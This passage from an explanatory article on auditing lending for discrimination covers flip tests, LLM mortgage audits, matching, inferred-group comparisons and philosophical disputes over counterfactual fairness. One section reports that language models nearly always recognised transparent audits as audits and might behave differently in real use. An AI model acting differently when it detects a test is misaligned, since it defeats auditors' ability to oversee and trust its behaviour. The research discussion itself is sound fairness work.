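Svea Ekonomi's country manager, Pasi Väre, told the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset that the company always made an overall assessment, that other lenders commonly used similar scoring, and that no outside body could set its lending criteria. Väre said the company would appeal, but it never did, and the decision became final. In a statement published by Equinet, the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, likewise said that other creditors apparently used such scoring without assessing each applicant's solvency.

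The company later lost a data-protection case over a different practice, its fixed upper age limit for credit, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019).

The tribunal's comparison with a woman or a Swedish speaker is an attribute flip, a test that changes one field, leaves the others alone and checks whether the man would have got the credit. The test needed no causal graph because the score used the protected attributes directly. If the service had scored him on his occupation and shopping habits instead, the flip would have shown no effect, even if being a man had lowered his score just as much through those features.

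A Finnish-speaking man with a city address might have lost the same points for his sex and language and still got the credit. Comparing only decisions would miss that loss, so testers should record scores as well whenever the lender will release them.

### Flips on language models

Large language models can take a loan application as ordinary text and recommend a decision or an interest rate. They have no published table of points, and their input includes the applicant's name. Researchers therefore submit pairs of applications that differ only in a stated race or in a name. The method comes from audits of employers, particularly a 2004 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan that used résumés with typically Black and typically White names. Names may also suggest class or age, so changing the name may change more than the implied race.

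In an early mortgage audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. The gap was largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans, but it appeared across the whole range of scores.

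A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in several generations of models, with race either stated outright or signalled by the borrower's name and location. Changing the location alters more than the protected field, because a lender could have reasons other than race for considering where a property is.

Both versions also found that a simple change to the instructions, such as telling the model to make unbiased decisions, could remove or reduce the gap. Such an instruction is a verbal form of fairness through unawareness. It may stop a model from responding to Ana's name, but the model would still receive her income of 42 and debt ratio of 41. Bowen and colleagues report that the models' race-blind recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. That may appeal to a bank, but it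 also means the models could reproduce any group differences that enter those decisions through income and credit history.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, to recommend interest rates for simulated applicants who differed only in stated race, and compared the resulting gaps with those in the actual mortgage market. With a short prompt, three of the models produced a gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points) that an earlier study had found between Black and White borrowers without adjusting for other differences. With a longer prompt that added details such as income and loan size, four of the five models exceeded the historical gap that remained after similar adjustments.

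The historical figure gives a sense of how large the models' gaps are, but it comes from comparing different people, whose unrecorded circumstances may also differ. The models' gaps come from two copies of one file with only the stated race changed. Stating race outright also makes it more conspicuous than it would be in most real applications.

The largest recent test found no reliable gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. They chose their main test before collecting data, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

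A result like this could mean that the test was too weak to detect a disparity. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran introduced disparities of known size, and their measurements tracked those sizes. A large gap would therefore have been hard to miss, though a small one could still exist.

Their other findings give reasons for caution about flip audits of any kind:

- The models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit.
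- When two applications had identical content, the models rated them equal whether the detail that differed was race or a hobby.
- In side-by-side comparisons, the candidate listed first gained as much as any demographic group did.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use, so passing an obvious audit is weak evidence about real lending. If the order of two files can shift a recommendation as much as race does, an auditor who always lists the White applicant first could mistake one effect for the other. The auditor should therefore randomise the order of the files, and should also change an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, to measure how much the output changes when nothing relevant has changed.

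The studies don't establish that models improved between 2024 and 2026, because they differ in their models, prompts and signals of race. Bowen and colleagues used real applications and sometimes stated race outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names. A fair comparison would require running old and new models on the same materials.

Some researchers now examine the mechanisms behind a model's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does this with 1,500 paired mortgage prompts built from 15 Black and 15 White names, with the same credit score, income, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio in each pair. As its title indicates, it concludes that a model can have biased internals even when its outputs are fair. If so, a model that passes the test may still fail on prompts unlike those tested.

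*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) makes explicit mentions of the applicant's sex neutral, rather than flipping them, and changes the model's internal activity. It does this by adding a steering vector, a pattern that strengthens or weakens a concept, here sex. The test uses 1,000 applicants from a South German credit dataset, each described by 20 variables. It can show whether the model would respond to the applicant's sex if it inferred it from the rest of the file, which editing a single word cannot show. But it still leaves the applicant's income and debt unchanged, so it does not compute a full counterfactual either.

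### Matching applicants instead of editing files

Changing only the protected field can also produce an applicant unlike almost any real one. If race and postcode are correlated because of segregation, changing the race and keeping the postcode gives a combination that is rare or absent in the model's training data. The model's output for that file may reveal little about how it treats real people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, give this as their reason for using a real person from the other group instead of an edited file.

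The procedure starts with a list of financial features considered legitimate grounds for a decision, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. The list excludes likely proxies for group membership, such as postcode. The procedure puts the features on a common scale so that dollar amounts don't outweigh percentages. For each applicant, it then finds the nearest person in the other group with the same recorded outcome, for example another good borrower. If the nearest person is too far away, the applicant can remain unmatched.

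Matching can detect some disparities that a flip misses. Suppose a lender ignores race but deducts points for certain postcodes. Flipping the race field leaves the postcode unchanged, so the score stays the same. A matched applicant of another race with similar finances may live in a neighbourhood without the deduction, in which case the gap between the two scores will include it.

The match is still a different person, so matching Ana with Ben would clear her lender of unfairness. The method treats the features on the list as given, including any disadvantage already present in them. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this limit: "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity." They describe their matches as stand-ins for use when no structural causal model is available.

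Matching on the recorded outcome hides another kind of disadvantage. If discrimination by employers causes some people to miss payments, the procedure will match them with people who missed payments for other reasons, so the comparison will not show the effect of that discrimination.

Popoola and Sheppard use the matches mainly to compare the reasons for decisions. They use integrated gradients, a technique that divides a model's score among its inputs, starting from a baseline file. They call a case "hidden bias" if two matched people get the same decision but their scores are divided differently among the inputs. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, an ordinary neural network showed hidden bias for about 68 percent of people. Three methods designed to equalise outcomes between the sexes raised the figure to about 90 percent, while training the network to keep its reasons consistent lowered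 it to about 17 percent. On US mortgage data from 2024, the same training lowered it from about half to 1 percent.

These percentages do not measure how many people the models discriminated against, because explanations can differ widely even when a lender treats everyone alike. If a lender scores everyone with the formula S = 2I − D, a baseline applicant with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 40 scores 50. Someone with an income of 47 and the same debt ratio scores 54, and all 4 extra points come from income. Someone with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 38 scores 52, and both extra points come from debt. The lender approves both, and their files are close, but their explanations share no factor and differ by 0.71 on Popoola and Sheppard's scale from 0 to 1.

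Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences in the inputs can produce a score above zero without any discrimination, but argue that good matches limit the problem. The example shows that the match has to be very close when both people are near the baseline. The choice of legitimate features also matters, and their list for the German data included age, which is itself a protected attribute.

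### Auditing a lender that doesn't record the attribute

Outside the mortgage market, US law prohibits most lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics. If a lender's data has no field for race, auditors can't test the effect of changing it, and they can't match applicants across groups without knowing which group each belongs to. They therefore infer each applicant's group from other information and compare the inferred groups.

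*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) applied this test to loans from a financial technology company, using inferred race and sex. It found racial and gender disparities in loan pricing that differences in risk did not explain, even though the company's algorithm was neutral on its face. A model that took race and sex into account could have reduced the disparities, but using one would have been unlawful disparate treatment. The audit covered only prices, so it could not show whether the company also discriminated in approving applications.

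Errors in the inferred attribute usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose one group pays 10 points more than another, and 20 percent of the people in each inferred group belong to the other. If the errors have nothing to do with price, the inferred groups will differ by only 6 points, because each average includes some members of the wrong group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* warns that the racial gaps it reports may be underestimates for this reason. But if the errors are related to price, they can distort the result in either direction. Inference from addresses, for example, works best in segregated neighbourhoods, where borrowers may pay different prices from members of the same group elsewhere.

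Errors distort a full counterfactual more than a group average. An analyst who wrongly assigned Ana to group 0 would infer Ben's background values for her and conclude that she would score 14 in the other group, instead of the 72 obtained using her correct group. The mistake reverses the direction of the supposed disadvantage, and a large sample won't correct her result.

### What each test catches

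The tests differ in what they hold fixed. In the table, "direct use" means the model responds to the protected attribute itself, and "earlier disadvantage" means the effect of group membership on things like income and debt.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip on a scoring model | Direct use of the recorded field | Proxies and earlier disadvantage; it can also fail a counterfactually fair score |
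| Name or race flip on a language model | A response to the name or stated race | Proxies, earlier disadvantage, and different behaviour outside a recognisable test |
| Matching on financial features | Direct use, and proxies left off the matching list | Disadvantage already present in the matched features or the recorded outcome |
| Comparison of inferred groups | Gaps in prices or approvals, including those caused by proxies | The cause of the gap and the effect on any one person; errors in the inferred group distort its size |
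| Full counterfactual | Direct use, proxies that group membership affects, and earlier disadvantage | Anything that the causal model leaves out or gets wrong |

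## What it means to say an applicant had belonged to another group

The analyst found Ana's counterfactual score of 72 by replacing A = 1 with A = 0 in the equations. That replacement could mean, for example, that Ana's parents belonged to the other group, that employers took her for a member of it, or that the lender received her file under a different name. These events lead to different scores, and some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that any of them would amount to a change of race.

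### Can race be a cause?

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in an experiment. A patient in a drug trial remains the same patient whether or not she takes the pill. But an attribute can change only if the unit itself, here the applicant, changes and is no longer the same unit, according to a passage from Holland quoted in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019). Holland and another statistician, Donald Rubin, summarized their position as "No causation without manipulation", a slogan cited in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). If they are right, the claim that Ana's group caused her refusal can mean only that group and refusal are correlated in the population.

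Kusner and colleagues say it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They describe an intervention on the protected attribute A as a "notational shortcut" for many more specific interventions, each of which might be feasible alone even if all of them together are not. Experimenters already change some aspects of race, for example by randomising the names on job applications.

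Ana's equations show what the shortcut might stand for. Suppose that employers cause the whole income penalty of 10 thousand a year, and that earlier lenders cause the 4 extra points of debt by charging her group more. Setting A = 0 then combines several changes that an analyst can also make separately:

| Who treats Ana as a member of the other group | Income | Debt ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
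| This lender only | 42 | 41 | 43 | refuse |
| Earlier lenders only | 42 | 37 | 47 | refuse |
| Employers only | 52 | 36 | 68 | approve |
| All of them | 52 | 32 | 72 | approve |

Every row describes something other people could have done differently, and none requires a change in Ana herself. But the table is correct only if employers and lenders cause the whole disadvantage. If some of the 10 thousand comes from her school or her parents' lack of savings, the table needs more rows, and it becomes harder to say what event the analyst has in mind.

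The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that an experiment can make sense even if it cannot be carried out. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but we understand what the experiment would involve. A problem arises when nobody can vary one property without varying all the others. It then makes no sense to ask whether a person's group caused an outcome or was only evidence of its causes.

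Race also presents the opposite difficulty, because too many different interventions could count as changing it. Weinberger discusses an imagined experiment that alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. The child's life would be so different that she might never apply for the job at issue. She might likewise never apply for a loan, so an analyst who changes Ana's group from birth also has to assume that she would still have applied to this lender for the same amount.

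Holland's objection therefore doesn't rule out the calculation, but it does oblige the analyst to say which intervention A = 0 stands for.

### Changing what the lender perceives

The legal scholar D. James Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause should be the decision-maker's perception of race. In the counterfactual, the decision-maker forms a different belief about the applicant's race, while the applicant and whatever their file already contained at that moment stay the same. This interpretation suits audits that change only a name, and it has become the usual one in research on discrimination.

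For Ana, it gives the same result as the attribute flip (the first row of the table), so it misses any disadvantage that arose before the application. It fits the Svea Ekonomi case better, because the score there used the applicant's sex and mother tongue directly.

Weinberger objects that perception can't simply replace race in a causal graph. If prior discrimination left a job candidate with fewer qualifications, the current employer's perception of her didn't cause that. Likewise, how a lender perceives Ana today can't have lowered her past wages. An analyst could add the perceptions of her earlier employers and lenders, but would then need the longer list of interventions again.

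A lender's perception of an applicant's race may include beliefs about social class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans also prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records. Researchers often try to isolate race by giving applicants of different races the same class and criminal record. If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, this removes some of the effect they want to measure. They might remove it on purpose because they think a decision-maker may fairly respond to class, but that is a moral judgement rather than a statistical correction.

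Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use an imaginary society of witches and muggles to show that the same movements have a different meaning depending on how the viewer classifies the person. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. Some viewers see her with a pointed hat and warts, others without. The first audience sees a witch casting a spell with a wand, while the second sees a woman waving a branch and talking to herself. The two versions therefore differ in more than the hat and the warts, though the anthropologist might suppose that nothing else has changed.

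Ana and Ben, who have identical files, raise the same difficulty. If the background variables average zero, the average income is 40 in Ana's group and 50 in Ben's. A loan officer who knows this could conclude from their income of 42 that Ana has done well for her group and Ben badly for his. They have the same income but differ in how it compares with their group's average, so someone has to decide whether the income or the comparison matters for a loan.

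Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of prosecutors, which found that Black and White arrestees with similar files were charged at similar rates. The study's researchers took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that similar charging rates show an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal arrest records equally, even though Black people run a higher risk of arrest.

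### Race as a bundle of parts

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", meaning a set of elements, some easier to change than others. Any one study changes only a few of them. An auditor could change the name and neighbourhood in a loan application, leave ancestry alone, and report the effect of those two changes.

An advantage of this approach is that it isn't meant to measure the effect of race as a whole. But it gives no rule for deciding what belongs in the bundle, which is the decision that matters most for Ana. If the bundle includes her income, her income changes along with her group and her score can rise as high as 72; otherwise, her score stays at 43.

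Weinberger adds that the bundle view misdescribes even a simple name audit. In their 2004 résumé study, Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names, because the people surveyed did not perceive them that way. The researchers needed names that would convey race to an employer, so they used names as signals of race, whether or not a name is also part of race.

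### No otherwise identical applicant

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, thinks that people debating manipulability have missed the real difficulty. Changing the outward signs of race is easy. In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann argues that treating such a change as a change of race reduces race to those signs.

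She defends the constructivist view that slavery, colonisation, segregated housing and schooling, and the hoarding of good jobs gave racial categories their content. She argues that because these categories shape what a person's other characteristics mean, it is a mistake to look for an otherwise identical person of another race.

She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that describes an action and evaluates it at the same time, as "cruel" does. To identify discrimination, an auditor therefore needs an account of the practices that make up the category and a moral theory of what is fair in that setting. The auditor can't first find discrimination by measuring a causal effect and then ask whether it was wrong. Her examples come from policing and prosecution, but she says the analysis extends to credit.

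An auditor who applied Kohler-Hausmann's approach to Ana's loan would ask what belonging to the disadvantaged group involves in this society, including lower pay and more expensive credit, and whether a lender wrongs the group's members by refusing them loans on the basis of those facts. The auditor would drop the comparisons with Ben and with a counterfactual Ana, and couldn't answer the new question from the 29-point difference in Ana's score. But the lender can't use Kohler-Hausmann's approach to calculate how much of a particular refusal is due to group, so it can't replace the calculation either.

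Weinberger answers Kohler-Hausmann with one of her own examples. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and other people step off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann points out that people are yielding to rank, not to a cape. Weinberger accepts this, but replies that putting a cape on someone who isn't Royal is still a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals better. He adds that a law against discrimination has to distinguish a refusal because of race from a refusal out of plain dislike, which means asking whether the person would have been refused anyway.

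His reply works well for a lender that reacts to a name. It is less help with Ana's lender, which never learns her group.

### Is low income an effect of the group or part of it?

In their 2020 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this criticism to the causal graph itself. A causal relation connects two things that exist independently, such as a thrown rock and a broken window. A constitutive relation connects a thing with what makes it what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, but they do not cause it.

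Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". An analyst could then intervene so that all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a temple instead. Under the graph's rules, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that "Catholic" wouldn't keep them, because practices like the Mass are part of what Catholicism is.

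*Modularity* requires each equation in a structural causal model to describe a separate mechanism, which an analyst can change without changing the others. If lower earnings are part of what it is to belong to the disadvantaged group, a programme that set every applicant's income at 60 would change the group as well as its members' incomes. The arrow from group to income would then mistakenly represent part of group membership as an effect of it, and better data could not correct the mistake.

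This would undermine abduction, the step that separates Ana's U₁ from the effect of her group on her income. If earning such incomes is part of belonging to the group, it is unclear what U₁ refers to. Lemma 1 has the same problem, because it classifies inputs as safe or unsafe by whether the group causes them.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Causal graphs usually treat choice of department as an effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the masculine reputation of a subject such as mathematics is part of what sex means socially.

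The objection has limits, and they acknowledge some of them. They accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic, just as Ana could earn 52 and still belong to her group. Their claim is about what a category means across a whole society, but a loan auditor can ask how one person would have fared with the categories unchanged. They also claim only that modularity would fail if something like papal infallibility were part of what Catholicism is.

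An analyst has to argue separately for each feature whether it is an effect of belonging to a group or part of what belonging means. If a pay gap narrows while people go on recognising the same groups, the gap looks more like an effect. Living in a segregated neighbourhood, or having a name that people associate with a group, is harder to classify.

### The social theory behind the comparison

Any counterfactual about race assumes a theory of what race is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, complain that researchers rarely state theirs. They group these theories into three kinds. Biological theories treat race as an inherited trait. Sceptics deny that races exist, so a counterfactual would have nothing to change. Constructivists hold that racial categories are products of history and power, and some keep the concept mainly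 to fight injustice.

Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness seems to need the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated. They reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to experiments on "race perception" on the grounds that nobody can say what a perception of race is without first saying what race is. But they dismiss the alternatives too quickly. A constructivist can consistently hold that employers pay people less after classifying them as members of a group, and can ask, without any biological theory of race, what Ana would have earned if employers had classified her differently.

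Their other argument concerns similarity. On a well-known philosophical account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. Similarity is vague, and the account can go wrong in simple cases, such as the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than one in which most people died, so a naive measure of similarity makes the claim false.

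Suppose Nora, who is Latina, earns 40,000 dollars a year, and a lender that looks only at income refuses her a mortgage it would have granted at 60,000. Whether she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina depends on her income in the most similar world where she is not. If she still earns 40,000 there, she would still have been refused. If she earns what she would have earned without the disadvantages of her group, she might have got it.

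Like Carey and Wu, Kasirzadeh and Smart take counterfactual fairness to mean imagining a world in which the applicant's group is different but their income is the same. Under the definition, however, income changes too whenever the causal model includes an effect of group on income. Which world to consider therefore depends on the model, which the analyst chose. Later in their paper, Kasirzadeh and Smart ask the better question of how anyone knows which features don't depend on race.

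### Manipulating a signal

Weinberger defends causal tests without claiming that anyone can change a person's race. His account has three variables: the category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name; and an outcome Y, such as approval. An ordinary intervention on S would cut its connection with C, since names assigned without regard to race would carry no information about it. In a *signal manipulation*, the experimenter instead changes S from the value it would have for one race to the value it would have for another. The applicant's race stays the same, but the lender receives the signal that an applicant of another race would have sent.

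Weinberger draws an analogy with art dealing. An authentic painting sells for more than a forgery that looks almost the same. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see how far the offers fall. The experiment changes the label, but buyers ultimately value authenticity. Weinberger argues that race can similarly be socially constructed without being the same thing as its signals.

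The idea also covers tests in which nobody alters an application. A 2006 study compared police traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers can't identify a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would then be evidence that officers were responding to race.

Weinberger accepts that the method breaks down if the list of signals has no clear end. Some academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's, copying the words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't prove that sexism had no effect on the real debate, because people read a smile differently on a man. But if the producers had adjusted the smile, they would have had to consider adjusting every other gesture too.

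A written loan application has few such signals, while an interview with a branch manager has many. Ana's file contains no name or other deliberate marker of group. Her income and debt carry some information about her group, but so do the qualifications in Weinberger's hiring example. He says that leaving those qualifications unchanged rests on a normative assumption that an employer may use them. His account can explain why a name audit works, but it can't settle whether Ana's lender should change her income when imagining her in another group.

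### Race at a higher level of description

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that income or a name might be part of race, but still treat race as a cause. They begin with a bird trained to peck at red objects. Crimson is a shade of red, so nobody can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson. A graph with "red" and "crimson" as separate causes would therefore violate modularity. But the bird still pecks at a crimson object because it is red, and an experimenter can easily test this.

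Their solution uses two causal models, a detailed one containing the shades and a simpler one containing only the broad colours. An *alignment* assigns each shade to its colour. The simpler model is a proper abstraction if intervening on the details and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. Mossé and colleagues call this condition *causal consistency*. For example, changing crimson to cyan must have the same effect on the bird as changing scarlet to turquoise, since both are changes from red to blue.

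For people, the detailed model could contain appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and work history, and the simpler model would contain race. Modularity then has to hold only within each model. This answers the claim that causal models are the wrong kind of model for discrimination, but the analyst still has to show that the alignment between the two models is roughly consistent. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing a name from Greg to Jamal and changing a university from Harvard to Howard both make it more likely that a résumé belongs to a Black applicant. The two changes may affect an employer differently.

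The same difficulty arises with Ana. Suppose that lower pay and more expensive credit are both part of belonging to her group. Removing the pay gap would raise her score by 25 points, and removing the difference in credit costs would raise it by 4. If either change could count as a change of group, "the effect of group" has no single value until the analyst says how to combine them. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any alignment for race would be consistent across many settings.

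They also distinguish two questions about discrimination. *Attribute discrimination* concerns what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group, and *norm discrimination* concerns what would have happened if the group itself had been constituted differently. If belonging to the disadvantaged group no longer lowered income or raised debt, Ana would score 72 at her lender, the same as if she changed groups. Ben, who belongs to the other group, would keep his score of 43, whereas changing groups would lower it to 14. A lender that wants to know what its applicants lose through discrimination may find the second question more useful, and answering it doesn't involve imagining that anyone's race is different.

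### Leaving the group unchanged

Some researchers avoid counterfactual changes of group. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) compares the actual world with a fictitious, normatively desired one in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023) develops a way to calculate what each person's data would be in that world. The method changes the mediators and the outcome but not the attribute. For example, if a woman's income is higher than 70 percent of comparable women's, the method replaces it with the income that is higher than 70 percent of comparable men's. The lender then trains its model on the adjusted data and adjusts new applicants' data in the same way before scoring them.

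The method identifies the fictitious Ana by her rank instead of by a fixed U₁. If incomes and debt are equally spread out in both groups, she would again have an income of 52 thousand, a debt ratio of 32 and a score of 72 on the original formula. If incomes in the other group were twice as spread out, she would be 4 thousand above the average instead of 2 thousand, and would earn 54 thousand.

The analyst still needs a graph to decide which features to adjust, so the constitutive objection remains. The analyst must also defend the choice of fair world, because moving everyone to the better-off group's distribution is only one possibility. If the fair world instead put both groups at the midpoint, with an average income of 45 and an equal share of the extra debt, Ana would score 57.5 and Ben 28.5. Ana would get the loan in either fair world, but Ben's score would be lower in the second.

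Another approach changes the background variables and leaves all the equations unchanged. The analyst asks what different starting conditions would explain a different result, instead of replacing the equation for A with A = 0. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives the first formal account of this kind of reasoning and presents it as a complement to interventions.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) applies backtracking counterfactuals to discrimination. Loftus also co-wrote the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. The new criteria keep the protected attribute fixed and leave every equation in the causal model unchanged, so they don't require modularity, the assumption that one equation can be changed without changing the others. One set of criteria compares people's opportunities, meaning the values of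 certain features that would go with a given decision. Another compares the effort people would need to reach those values from their present ones.

We can work out both for Ana and Ben. If the background variable for debt stays the same, each needs an income of 44.8 thousand a year to reach the cut-off of 50. The effort measured by income is equal, at another 2.8 thousand a year, but the U₁ they need is very different. Ana would have to earn 4.8 thousand more than the average for her group, while Ben could earn 5.2 thousand less than the average for his.

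The verdict therefore depends on which features count as opportunity. Bynum and colleagues found this by testing four predictors on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. When they counted the entrance exam score as part of a student's opportunity, none of the four met their standard of equal opportunity, including one that made random predictions.

They found a similar result in a simulation of hiring with age as the protected attribute. If age-related circumstances had already affected a qualification, and the analyst considered that unfair, no predictor could pass. The remedy would have to change how people acquire the qualification. A lender can learn from this that adjusting a score has limits, but not whether Ana's group changed the decision about her.

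### Race, sex, age and language

The intervention has to suit the attribute. A brother and sister usually have the same parents, neighbourhood and family wealth, so an analyst who imagines changing an applicant's sex from birth can leave the family as it was. Changing an applicant's race from birth would normally mean changing the parents' race too. The analyst then has to decide whether the parents' wages and savings also change, and how many generations back to go.

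When the counterfactual changes an applicant's sex, much of the difficulty is deciding what else should change with it. Mossé and colleagues describe an audit in which a man and a woman go to the same interview, both wearing skirts and makeup. They are dressed alike, but the employer is comparing a woman who follows the usual norms of dress with a man who does not. A good auditor might choose that comparison deliberately, but it isn't the same as comparing a typical man with a typical woman.

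The US Supreme Court faced a related choice in *Bostock*, where an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An auditor faces the same choice when a lender turns down a joint application from two men married to each other, because the auditor could change the sex of one applicant or both.

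Everyone passes through different ages, so a change of age seems easier to imagine, but at least some of the file has to change with it because a 25-year-old can't have 20 years of credit history. The applicant could be older by having been born earlier and applying today, or by waiting 30 years and applying in a different economy. Age also has a social side. Mossé and colleagues discuss a child, Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", an explanation that appeals to what people expect of children as well as to a number of years. Retirement may play a similar role in how a lender treats older applicants.

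With language, the attribute flip and the full counterfactual can differ greatly. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the tribunal only had to change the applicant's recorded mother tongue. A full counterfactual would give him a childhood in a Swedish-speaking home, perhaps with different parents, in a different region and with different job prospects. Learning Swedish as an adult would be a third kind of change, since it would alter his skills but not his mother tongue. The constitutive objection is weaker here than for race, because people belong to a language group by speaking the language natively, so it is easier to regard income as separate from group membership.

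### What to write down

Kasirzadeh and Smart end with a table of questions for anyone who uses counterfactuals about social categories. Combined with the disputes above, they suggest that an analyst should record the following before drawing a graph:

- What the protected attribute refers to, such as ancestry, self-identification or classification by other people, and whose account of it the analyst relies on.
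- What event the change of group stands for, who would act differently, and from what date.
- Which features change with the group and which stay the same. For each one, the analyst should say whether it is an effect of the group, a part of it or a signal of it.
- What the comparison is with: the other group as it is now, or a world in which the groups no longer differ.
- Why a difference between the actual and counterfactual results would be unfair.
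- What the coding leaves out, for instance by reducing race to 0 or 1.
- How the result changes under a rival interpretation that a critic could reasonably defend.

For Ana, the record might read as follows. A is the group to which employers and lenders assign a person. Setting A = 0 means that, from her first job onwards, they all treat her as they treat members of the other group as it is today. Her income and debt ratio change because that treatment affects them. Her schooling and her parents' wealth stay the same, so the result leaves out any disadvantage that came through them. Coding the group as 0 or 1 also leaves out how differently people within a group may fare. The moral premise is that a lender should not pass on a penalty that others imposed on her because of her group. On this interpretation she would score 72 and get the loan. She would score 47 if only her earlier lenders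 had treated her differently and 43 if only this lender had, and this lender would still refuse her in both cases.

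## Drawing the causal graph and deciding which influences are unfair

An analyst who has written down what a change of group means can draw a graph of everything that change would affect. The graph for Ana's lender follows from its equations and has five arrows:

- group → income
- group → debt ratio
- income → debt ratio
- income → score
- debt ratio → score

A real lender has no such equations. Its files show which features are correlated but not which cause which, so the analyst has to use other knowledge to draw most of the arrows in the causal graph. The analyst then has to make a moral judgment about which influences are unfair, because an applicant's group can influence a loan decision without that being unfair.

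### From a loan file to a graph

1. Begin with the decision. The arrows into it come from the inputs of the lender's model, so the lender can read them off its own formula. A graph that includes repayment also needs an arrow from the decision to repayment, as Lam (2024) points out in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, because nobody can default on a loan they never received.
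2. Take each feature in the file and ask whether the chosen change of group would alter it. If so, connect group to it, directly or through another feature.
3. Ask which features alter one another, as income alters debt.
4. Add the factors that nobody recorded, with arrows to everything they affect.

When in doubt, draw the arrow. It may turn out to have no strength once the analyst fits the equations, whereas leaving it out assumes from the start that the influence is zero. For a typical consumer loan, the answers might look like this:

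| Variable | Does group affect it? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes, if employers hire by group | Income, credit history |
| Income | Yes, through employment and pay | Debt ratio, repayment, decision |
| Debt ratio | Yes, through income and the price of earlier loans | Credit history, repayment, decision |
| Credit history | Yes, through income and debt | Decision |
| Terms of the new loan | Yes, if the lender sets them by group or by features that group affects | Repayment |
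| Age | No | Income, credit history |
| Parents' wealth (usually unrecorded) | Depends on when the change of group begins | Schooling, savings, debt |

The graph depends on what it means to change an applicant's group, as parents' wealth shows. If Ana had belonged to the other group from birth, her parents' wealth might have been different too, which would make it a mediator. In the record drawn up for her, the change begins with her first job, so her parents' wealth stays the same. Parents' wealth still differs between the groups, because the parents' own group affected both their wealth and how employers classify their children. Part of the income gap therefore comes from parents' wealth and would remain after the change.

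In *CausalFairnessInAction*, a software package from Amazon, Mahajan separates three routes that can connect an applicant's group to a decision. Group can affect the decision directly, affect it through mediators, or be correlated with it because the two share a cause. Mahajan calls the third route spurious because changing someone's group would not alter anything along it.

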